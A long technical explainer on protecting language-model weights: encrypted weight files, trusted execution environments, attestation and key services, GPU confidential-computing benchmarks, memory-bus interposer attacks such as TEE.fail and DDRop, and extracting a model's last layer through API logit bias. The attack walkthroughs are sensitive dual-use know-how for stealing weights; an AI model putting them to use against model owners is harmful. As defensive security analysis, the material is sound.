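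Wrapping makes keys easier to manage. To change the master key, the owner re-encrypts a list of short keys rather than many gigabytes of weights. Separate keys also help the owner stay within limits on how much data can be encrypted. AES-GCM, Zhu and colleagues' example of a symmetric method, can encrypt about 69 GB in one message, while a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 GB. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weight files are large enough to exceed such limits, especially if an owner uses one key for many models.

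For each matrix, the file also contains a tag that reveals any change to the encrypted numbers. The file's header is protected by a digital signature, which is created with a secret key and can be checked by anyone with the public key. The header stays readable so that existing software can load matrices one at a time, but it lists the name and dimensions of every matrix, which discloses much of the architecture that Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to hide.

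Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the file but not the keys, and they leave the protection of the keys to a separate service. This assumption covers a thief who downloads the file from a public website, but not a host that legitimately runs the model. Like the phone's owner, the host runs software that receives the keys and decrypts the matrices in ordinary memory. The file can include rules about where the model may run, but the host's own software enforces some of them, and the host can change that software. Only the rules that the key service enforces can constrain the host, and the service needs a way to check what is running on the host's machine.

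### Isolation and attestation

The June 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic gets this information from the hardware. It assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the host's operating system, its network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. That environment may contain one program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

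The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the host's software never receives. It also disables breakpoints, traces and performance counters, which programmers use to watch a program run, because they would let the host follow the computation. The protected program can communicate only through a fixed channel, and the host's software relays the messages.

The model owner also needs attestation, because isolation alone does not show whether the host has started the agreed program or an imitation that saves the weights to disk. As the hardware loads the software, it computes a measurement, which is a hash, or short fingerprint, that changes completely if even one byte of the software changes. The hardware puts the measurement in a statement signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program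 it approved.

The program is a loader that can run many different models. The host can read the program file before starting it, so the file contains no secrets. The weights and architecture arrive later as encrypted data.

### Releasing the key step by step

The key service is a program that holds the wrapping key and decides who may use it. Suppose the lender's weights are again 2 and 3, and the owner encrypts them by adding a weight key of 4 to each, which gives 6 and 7. The owner then wraps the weight key by adding a wrapping key of 9, which gives 13. The host stores 6, 7 and 13, and the key service holds the 9. Adding a number is far too weak for real use, where both steps would use a method such as AES-GCM, but the order of events is the same:

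1. The host starts the protected program, and the hardware measures it.
2. The program creates a temporary key pair for RSA, an old public-key method. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains both the public key and the measurement.
4. The program sends the statement and the wrapped key, 13, to the key service through the host.
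5. The key service checks the signature and the measurement. It unwraps the weight key, 13 − 9 = 4, and encrypts it with the temporary public key. To do this it raises 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31.
6. The program receives 31, raises it to the power of 7, its secret key, and takes the remainder after division by 33. The result is 4. It subtracts 4 from 6 and 7 and has the weights.

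The host relayed every message and saw the numbers 33, 3, 13 and 31, but the secret 7 never left the protected memory. Numbers this small give no security. Real RSA uses keys hundreds of digits long and adds randomness during encryption.

The signature has to cover the public key and the measurement together. If it covered only the measurement, the host could start the approved program, take the signed statement and attach its own public key, and the key service would then encrypt the weight key for the host. Replaying an old statement doesn't work either, because the reply can be read only with the old temporary private key, which the program lost when it stopped.

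A user can check the same kind of statement and encrypt a prompt with the signed public key, as in Liu and Zhang's system, but the design doesn't require this. If the user sends prompts over an ordinary secure connection that ends at the host, the host can read them, though the weights stay secret.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three ways to host the key service. The most convenient is to use the cloud company's own, under the model owner's account. Some of these services can already be set to release a key only to a program with a particular measurement.

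The design's weak point is that anyone who can edit the key service's rules can give themselves access to the weights. An attacker who takes over the account of one of the model owner's administrators could find the encrypted weights in cloud storage, look up which key protects them, add a rule that lets the attacker's own account decrypt them, and request the key. The service would release the key because the new rule allows it, so the attacker wouldn't have to access the protected hardware or break any encryption. The cloud company could also bypass the rules, since it operates the key service, and would then have both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them.

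The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company or in its own building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this removes the risk that an attacker edits the policy. That holds for the cloud account, but somebody still administers the owner's machine, and an attacker who took over that machine could steal the keys. The owner also has to build the service, secure the internet connection to it, and write the code that checks attestation statements. If that code contains a mistake, such as accepting a statement without properly checking its signature, the host can use a malicious program to get the key.

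The last option is to run the key service inside the trusted execution environment. The key originates there and never leaves, so neither an administrator nor the cloud company can release it by changing a rule. However, some of these environments have no trusted permanent storage, so the key disappears when the program stops. The owner can hold the key in the memory of a protected program that runs continuously, but a power failure could then make the encrypted weights permanently unreadable. The owner would therefore need another copy of the model, which would also need protection.

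Wherever the key service runs, the owner must keep its list of approved programs up to date. Suppose the owner finds a flaw in version 1 of the protected program and replaces it with version 2, but leaves version 1 on the list. The host can start version 1 again, obtain the key with a genuine statement, and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave", where an enclave is the protected area. A program started in debugging mode is similarly dangerous because the host can watch it run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a protected program needs to load the weights.

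### Checking that the program matches its source code

Attestation identifies the running program but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program could still send the weights to the host because of a mistake or because somebody planted malicious code. The design therefore lets the model owner and the host read the source code, and users too if it is open source.

Reading the source code is not enough, because the hardware measures the program built from it. A host that built the program could have added a function that copies the weights, and if the model owner built it, users could suspect a function that copies their prompts. An attacker who broke into the computer that builds the program could add either function, and people who had read the source would not know.

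With a reproducible build, the parties don't have to trust whoever built the copy that runs. Each party builds the program from the same source and checks that the result matches the published version byte for byte. Ordinary builds often don't match, for instance because the tools insert the current time into the file. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packing it into the final image that the hardware measures. If the parties can't achieve this, they can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or rely on a third party that publishes its own checks. Both options are weaker, because a tool may miss a small change and a third party may be careless.

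A matching build still contains any flaws in the tools and code used to make it. A compromised compiler, for example, can put the same malicious code into every copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that showed build tools for protected programs being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. They advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. This is harder for a language model than for a small service, because the model's numerical work usually relies on large software libraries, and any flaw in them could expose the weights.

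### RAND's security levels 4 and 5

How much of this an owner needs depends on who might want the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of protection in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attackers that range from state-sponsored groups to the most capable states, and RAND recommends them for models whose theft would be dangerous. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report strongly recommends trusted execution environments at these levels, where they are available, and sets three conditions:

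- The environment must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the environment and stay there.
- The code must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must confirm that it does not leak the weights.

The second condition rules out the first two places for the key service, including the convenient one. The first condition may be the hardest to meet, because researchers with physical access to the machine have extracted keys from such hardware. At level 5, RAND also recommends that the owner employ experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

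These levels can also mean protecting the weights from the model owner's own staff. Ordinarily, the owner trains the model on its own computers and encrypts it afterwards, so a thief would target the unencrypted copy that exists before then. The owner can instead train in a well-guarded system and destroy the readable copy after encrypting the weights, or train inside a trusted execution environment. The second option leaves nobody with a readable copy, but makes it harder for the owner's researchers to study the model. The 2025 design covers only running finished models, not protected training.

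### Extending the protection to graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors, which are connected to the main processor by a data link. If the protection covered only the main processor, the host could read the weights on the link or in the graphics processor's memory.

Nvidia's recent graphics processors have their own protected mode. The protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them to send over the link to the graphics processor, which decrypts them again. Both processors provide signed statements, so the key service can check both before it releases the weight key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler design in which only the graphics processor can decrypt the weights, and the main processor passes them on still encrypted. A third design attaches an ordinary graphics processor to the protected area and blocks all other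 access to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this design not fully secure, because the data crosses the link unencrypted.

The 2025 design treats the graphics processor as a single device and does not cover the connections between processors, although the largest models need more than one. Nvidia's Blackwell generation also encrypts those connections. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), from the company Confidential.ai, measured how the protection affects performance on a machine with eight B200 processors, switching it on and off while keeping everything else the same. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a single processor of the previous generation in Google's cloud.

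| Test | Model and processors | Conditions | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | Unmodified serving software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Adapted software, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Recommended settings, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Recommended settings, long answers | 2.8% and 3.6% in two measurements |
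| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Recommended settings, short answers | 14.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | Ten requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | Five requests per second | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the last two losses in the table as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference in speed by the slower, protected speed. The table's percentages are relative to the normal speed in every row. The researchers also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

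Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic on the graphics processor, but it does slow communication. The main processor controls the graphics processor through a stream of short commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. A common serving program sent about 185 commands to produce one token for each request in a batch, which added more than two milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of commands in advance and sending it as one. In a test program, this cut the increase in running time from 141% to 4%.

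The large loss in the first row has a different cause. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the graphics processor starts on the next one. Protected mode makes the graphics processor wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copying to a separate worker process removed nearly all of the loss.

With several graphics processors, software cannot remove all of the slowdown. Encryption reduces the capacity of the connections between them by 10% to 18%, so the slowdown depends on what share of their time they spend exchanging data. They exchange the most while processing the prompt, so short answers are slowed more than long ones. Four processors lost less speed than eight because fewer of them had to exchange results, and they still produced 94% as much output as eight. Loading the weights is also slower, at 3.5 to 10 GB per second in different tests instead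 of about 52. A 16 GB model would take two to five seconds to load instead of a third of a second, but this happens only once.

Even the worst of these figures is far smaller than the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown of homomorphic encryption, but they measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and did not time the attestation. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, switched off, so they do not claim their setup was fully secure.

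### Gemini on customers' premises

The best-known product of this kind is Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in a customer's own data centre. It can run Gemini, Google's proprietary family of language models. Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that the models would soon be available this way, on Blackwell processors with Nvidia's protected mode. Nvidia wrote in a later post that customers could deploy them. Dell names the server model it supplies for this purpose in *A Partnership Made for Data Control*.

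The customers are organisations such as hospitals, banks and government departments that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. Each one both hosts and uses the model, like the bank that runs a vendor's credit model, so the hardware mainly has to keep Google's weights from the customer. The sellers talk mostly about protecting the customer's data, but IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that the protection also secures sensitive code in Gemini against unauthorised access.

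Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, offers Gemini on premises too. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a press article available as an anonymous repost, quotes a speaker named Driggers, who says the hardware belongs to Cirrascale or the customer and contains the actual model, "completely outside of Google". The description comes from the seller, and the repost is weak evidence. If this is accurate, Google has put the weights of a leading commercial model on machines that other companies own.

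An air-gapped server has no connection to outside networks, so it cannot fetch the weight key from a service at Google each time it starts. The key service would have to run in the customer's building or inside the trusted execution environment, unless somebody briefly connected the server to load the weights. In each case the customer has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes, so Google depends heavily on the hardware's resistance to physical attack.

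### Keys copied today and quantum computers

A host stores the encrypted weights and relays the message that contains the weight key, so it can also copy both in the hope of decrypting them later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this among the risks under its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later".

In the example, the host recorded the public key, 33 and 3, and the encrypted weight key, 31. To find the secret key, it has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. It then multiplies 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, and looks for a number whose product with 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. That number is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. With 7 as the secret key, the host can decrypt 31 to get the weight key, 4, and use it to read the weights. Ordinary computers cannot factor the numbers in real RSA keys, which have more than 600 digits. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm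 that Peter Shor published in 1994. A variant of that algorithm breaks the elliptic-curve methods that many systems use instead of RSA.

The danger lies in using public-key encryption to send the weight key to the protected program. The temporary key does not help, since the attacker can compute the secret from the recorded public key. The symmetric encryption of the weights is much less exposed, because the best known quantum attack on a 256-bit AES key still needs around 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. If the wrapping key is also symmetric, as in the example, the wrapped key stored beside the weights is safe for the same reason.

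The American standards institute NIST published a replacement for this step, ML-KEM, in August 2024. It relies on a version of learning with errors, the problem that protects the secret in the two-weight model. No efficient quantum attack on this problem is known. The key service takes the protected program's public key and produces a random shared secret and a ciphertext from which only the program can recover that secret. Because the key service cannot choose the secret, it then encrypts the weight key with it, using AES.

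Using ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys, adds little data. In ML-KEM-768, the middle of its three sizes, the public key takes up 1,184 bytes and the ciphertext 1,088, compared with about 256 bytes each for RSA-2048. Intel's version of attestation leaves a program only 64 bytes for its own data in the signed statement, so the program includes a hash of its public key there and sends the key, whatever its size, separately.

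The key service's reply normally also travels over an encrypted internet connection. To decrypt its recording later, a host would have to break both layers, so using ML-KEM in either would stop it. The signatures on attestation statements are less urgent to replace, because a quantum computer could forge them only once it exists, and the key service can stop accepting the old kind before then. However, the signing keys are built into the hardware, so the change may require new processors.

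Switching to ML-KEM cannot protect a weight key that the host has already recorded in transit. Encrypting the same weights again under a new key does not help either, because the host still has the old file. The owner has to switch before uploading a model. Switching late may not matter for many commercial models, since a model stolen today could be worth little by the time anyone can decrypt it. It matters more for a model trained on medical records, which may have memorised some of them, or for one whose abilities would still be dangerous years later.

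## Physical attacks on verified hardware, 2025 and 2026

A customer who runs a vendor's model on its own premises can open the server, and so can a cloud company's technicians. The processor is hard to tamper with, but it has too little space for everything a protected program uses, so most of the program's data sits in memory modules, small circuit boards that plug into sockets near the processor. The processor encrypts what it writes to these modules and decrypts what it reads back. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attached cheap devices to the connection between the processor and the modules and got around the protection without breaking the cipher.

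The device is an interposer, a board that fits between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer only records the traffic, while an active one also interferes with it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that watching the unencrypted memory addresses reveals which parts of its memory a protected program is using. Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack in October 2025 and described it in a 2026 poster, *TEE.fail*. They built their equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, and put the cost of earlier equipment at around $170,000.

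The attacks target three kinds of trusted execution environment. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

### Equal data, equal ciphertexts

On servers, all three use deterministic encryption. The ciphertext depends on the data, the address and a key that stays the same while the machine runs, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for defending against physical attacks, identifies this determinism as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and an earlier attack called Battering RAM.

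Suppose a protected program writes 2, then 3, then 2 again to the same memory address, and the memory module receives 71, 18 and 71. At another address, 2 might become 44. A host that records the received values can tell that the first and third numbers are equal. If it ever learns that 71 stands for 2, it can recognise every later 2 at that address. Semantic security, the standard for public-key encryption, rules out this kind of comparison.

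This method is poorly suited to extracting model weights. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations for the host to list. Signing keys are easier to extract because the program that uses them performs a predictable calculation.

In TEE.fail, the signing program fills a small table with values anyone can compute, then looks up one entry for each base-4 digit of a secret number. Suppose the secret is 27, which is 123 in base 4, and the table entries for the digits 0 to 3 are stored as 62, 18, 55 and 90. If the host sees the program fetch 18, 55 and 90, it can read off the digits 1, 2 and 3 and compute 16 + 8 + 3 = 27. In ECDSA, the signature method used here, anyone who knows the secret number behind a single signature can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation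 to obtain an Intel attestation key.

### Four attacks and what they obtained

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, was the direct predecessor of TEE.fail. According to Intel, it used a passive interposer to build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their plaintexts. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer that maps two addresses to the same memory location. This gave the researchers read and write access to memory that SGX was supposed to protect.

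The Leuven group had already created such duplicate addresses in 2024 in an attack called BadRAM, using equipment that SecurityWeek says cost $10. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The Battering RAM interposer, which cost about $50, can avoid detection by staying inactive. KU Leuven says the new attack is evidence that the underlying hardware remains exposed.

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. TEE.fail extended passive attacks to DDR5, the current type, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) did the same for active attacks. The parts listed in *DDRop* cost $159 per device, excluding labour and development.

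| Attack | Memory and processors | What the interposer does | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX | Records traffic | Intel gives no figure | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4; third-generation Intel Xeon with SGX, and AMD with SEV-SNP | Redirects addresses | About $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; a way past SEV-SNP |
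| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5; fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5; Intel with TDX or SGX, and AMD with SEV-SNP | Discards writes | $159 | On TDX, the memory of other virtual machines and forged attestation; less on AMD |

A host already has the access these attacks need, since it controls the server's software and can reach the memory sockets. Software control matters even for passive attacks. The TEE.fail device can monitor only one of a server's many memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

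AMD had tried to prevent such attacks on its Zen 5 processors by stopping the host's software from reading the ciphertexts in memory, but an interposer reads them from the wires. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a protected virtual machine.

### Putting old data back

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads back the latest value it wrote. In the example above, suppose the program replaces 2 with 3, so the memory should change from 71 to 18. If the interposer makes the memory module discard the second write, the memory still holds 71. The processor later decrypts this correctly to 2 and cannot detect that the number is out of date.

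DDRop does this at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the connection down. Installing the board takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the interposer to attack the tables that determine which part of memory each virtual machine may use. Intel's trusted firmware clears the space for a new table by writing empty entries. The interposer discards those writes, so entries the attacker prepared in advance remain. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

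In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to switch somebody else's virtual machine into debugging mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original data, so the machine kept running and its attestation looked unchanged.

The attackers also changed the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The processor then signed a statement that this machine was running an approved program, when it was running a different program they had chosen. The signature was genuine, so they did not need to steal a key.

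### Why a forged statement is worse than a leaked page

Stealing one attestation key can be enough to get a whole model, while one leaked page of memory is of little use. Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A page of that size holds 2,048 two-byte weights, and a 16 GB model fills almost four million pages.

A host with a stolen attestation key can get the model's weights without running the program that the model owner approved. It writes a statement containing its own public key and the approved measurement, and signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid and the measurement is correct, so the key service encrypts the weight key with the host's public key. In the lending example, the host decrypts the reply to get the weight key, 4, and subtracts it from the stored numbers, 6 and 7, to get the weights.

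The host can create this statement on any computer and use the same attestation key to request other models, including ones that owners upload later. The key service has little basis for rejecting these requests, since Chuang and colleagues took their keys from machines that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status.

A host can also use DDRop to get the same weight key, by falsifying a virtual machine's measurement. TDX has an optional stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, that checks for tampering and stops DDRop from altering other customers' virtual machines. The mode does not stop an attacker from changing the measurement of its own virtual machine, so a host that wants the weights can start one itself, falsify its measurement, and have the key service send it the weight key.

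Better protection for the attestation key would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers share a master key protected by SGX. They extracted an ordinary application key from one computer's memory and used it to obtain the master key without Intel's attestation key. A host could presumably attack a model-loading program the same way, looking for the temporary secret key that the program uses to receive the weight key.

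### The Nvidia result

An attack on the main processor can put large models at risk even though they run on graphics processors. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a reposted press article, reports that TEE.fail defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. In Nvidia's case, the researchers defeated the arrangement around the graphics processor, but they do not report extracting keys or data from the graphics processor itself.

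The researchers forged the Intel statement with a stolen key and combined it with a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer. Software built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs under TDX, accepted both. The researchers could then run graphics workloads, including one behind a language-model interface, with no protection. The Nvidia statement described a real graphics processor but didn't establish that it was in the attacker's machine. The model owner relied on the Intel statement to establish that.

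The result is just as bad for a model owner whose key service sends the weight key to the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's alternative, in which only the graphics processor can decrypt the weights, might protect the weights better. If the key service encrypted the weight key directly for the graphics processor named in a borrowed statement, that statement would not help the host. The graphics processor would also have to reject any command from the host to return the decrypted weights.

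### The manufacturers' replies

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent such attacks. Against someone with physical access, the encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to assign a CVE, the standard catalogue number for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. After DDRop, both companies again said that physical attacks were out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

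The manufacturers can fairly say they published these limits beforehand. But customers buy the hardware largely to keep the host out, and the host is usually the party with physical access. The same company normally owns the building and operates the virtual machines, so the customer has to trust it as owner while distrusting it as operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, describes this assumption clearly.

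That assumption makes sense when the attacker is an outsider who has broken into the cloud company's software, or an administrator who has no access to the server room. It doesn't cover a cloud company that decides to take the weights, or a bank that runs a vendor's model in its own building. For the most sensitive weights, RAND recommends protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD say these products do not provide.

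The companies respond differently to attacks that a host can carry out through software alone, because their threat models include such attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host could interfere with how the processor sets up its memory protection at startup, which would let the host read protected memory and forge attestation statements. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE and issued firmware updates.

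*Mior* (2026) achieved similar results in September with a related method, again without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software to extract the secret seed for the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors. Even a model owner who could rule out physical access would therefore have to keep up with firmware updates, and might need to exclude older processors.

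### Countermeasures available now and later

The most thorough remedy is memory encryption that changes with every write and detects old data. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had both properties, but Chuang and colleagues put its limit at 512 MB of protected memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version. Such encryption needs a version number for each block of memory, and a terabyte contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes, the amount a processor usually reads at once. The processor has no room for that many version numbers, so it has to store most of them in the same exposed memory and protect them too, which takes extra reads and checks. Intel told the researchers that it cannot add better encryption to existing processors through an update, so owners would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues consider it an open research question how to build such hardware for large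 memories.

Cryptographic integrity is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel recommends it as a defense against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It doesn't provide freshness, and it can't detect TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without altering it.

Model owners can also restrict which machines may receive the key. An attestation certificate identifies a particular processor, so the key service can keep a list of processors known to be in secure buildings and refuse all others. An attestation key stolen from an unlisted machine could not then be used to obtain the model owner's key. Intel suggests that platform owners identify their machines by certificate in this way. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a recognised cloud.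 *TEE Anchor* proposes a common system in which organisations vouch for their machines, whichever company made the processors.

Standard attestation does not check location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker can divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation statement to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. Affected systems include Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

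Proof of location helps against an outsider with a stolen key, but much less against the host. If a bank runs the vendor's model in its own data centre, the bank can open the machine without moving it from the approved location. The vendor would need its own guards, or a third party that both sides trust, to control access to the server.

Guarded data centres make an attack harder, and owners can use them today. The guards have to watch the host's staff as well as visitors, because a technician with access to the server can install a DDRop board in a few minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention that somebody could plant a board during delivery, or that the authorities could compel a cloud company to give them access.

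Keys can also be revoked, but this mainly limits the damage after a theft. A manufacturer can revoke a processor's certificate, and a key service that checks for this will refuse further requests. Somebody first has to discover the theft, however, and a passive interposer leaves the stolen key working normally. After a revocation, a host with many servers could extract a key from another one. With DDRop's false measurements there may be no stolen key to revoke, although the manufacturer or the owner could still exclude the whole machine. These measures can't recover weights that the host has already decrypted.

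## Copying a model through its predictions

A user can copy the two-weight lending model with two queries. The application (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2, and (0, 1) scores 3. These scores are the weights, and the user gets them even if the host stores only ciphertexts and the model owner never shares the secret key. Encryption hides the numbers that go into the computation, but a correct scheme must return the same answers as the unencrypted model, and those answers depend on the weights. Semantic security doesn't prevent this, because the user is supposed to read the prediction.

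Researchers call copying a model through its predictions "model extraction" or "model stealing". *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Many owners keep their weights on their own servers and let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs, but Oliynyk et al. (2023) warn in a survey that this alone does not protect a model.

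As with the attacks on the secret key, announcing only whether a score is above 10 slows the copying but doesn't prevent it. The application (5, 0) fails and (6, 0) succeeds, so the first weight is at most 10/5 = 2 and more than 10/6 ≈ 1.67. Similarly, (0, 3) fails and (0, 4) succeeds, so the second weight is between 2.5 and 3.33. If the weights are whole numbers, they must be 2 and 3. If not, the user can narrow the range with more closely spaced inputs. For example, if 5.00 fails and 5.01 succeeds, the first weight is between 1.996 and 2. A user who doesn't know the threshold can learn the weights only in proportion to it, but that is enough to predict every decision.

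### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues used a similar idea on commercial language models. After processing a prompt, a language model has a hidden vector of h numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. There are far more scores than hidden numbers. Llama-3-8B, for example, computes about 128,000 scores from a hidden vector of length 4,096.

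Suppose a model has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and h is 2. The rows of W are (2, 3) for "yes", (1, 1) for "no" and (0, 1) for "maybe". Three prompts give these scores:

| Hidden vector (secret) | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 18 | 7 | 4 |

The user sees the scores but not the hidden vectors. The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second, and every later prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists. Each list has three numbers, but all the lists lie in a plane, so the user knows that h is 2.

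With a real model, the user collects more than h lists and counts how many are independent. Rounding keeps any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so the user computes singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first h values are large, and the rest contain only rounding error. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models for which they knew h, and their result was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

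The same lists also reveal the last layer. Placing the first two side by side gives a row for each token: (5, 8) for "yes", (2, 3) for "no" and (1, 2) for "maybe". In each row, the first number is the sum of the token's two true weights, and the second number is the first weight plus twice the second weight. The true weights for "yes" are 2 and 3, which give 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. In general, the user obtains W × G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix made up of the hidden vectors, and so recovers W up to a linear transformation.

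More questions would not reveal G, because a model with the altered rows and suitably altered hidden vectors gives the same answers as the original. For example, the altered rows produce the scores 5, 2 and 1 from the hidden vector (1, 0), and the original rows produce the same scores from (1, 1). The altered layer therefore works as well as the real one for someone who wants a working copy.

### What the attack cost in 2024

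No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and let users add a number of their choice, called a bias, to the scores of up to 300 tokens. Together, these features let a user work out how far any token's score was from that of a reference token. Suppose "yes" scores 5 and "maybe" scores 1, too low to make the top five. The user adds 100 to "maybe", raising its score to 101 and putting it on the list. Softmax and the logarithm subtract the same amount from every score, so the reported values still differ by 101 − 5 = 96. Subtracting the added 100 gives −4, so "maybe" originally scored 4 less than "yes". The user keeps "yes" in one of the five places as the reference, so each query reveals four more scores relative to it.

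With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they found and asked them not to publish two.

| Model | Hidden size h | Cost of finding h | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
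| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested forbidding queries that use both the bias and the probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it. A user who can set the bias but can't see the probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed shows how far the token's score was below the top score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query.

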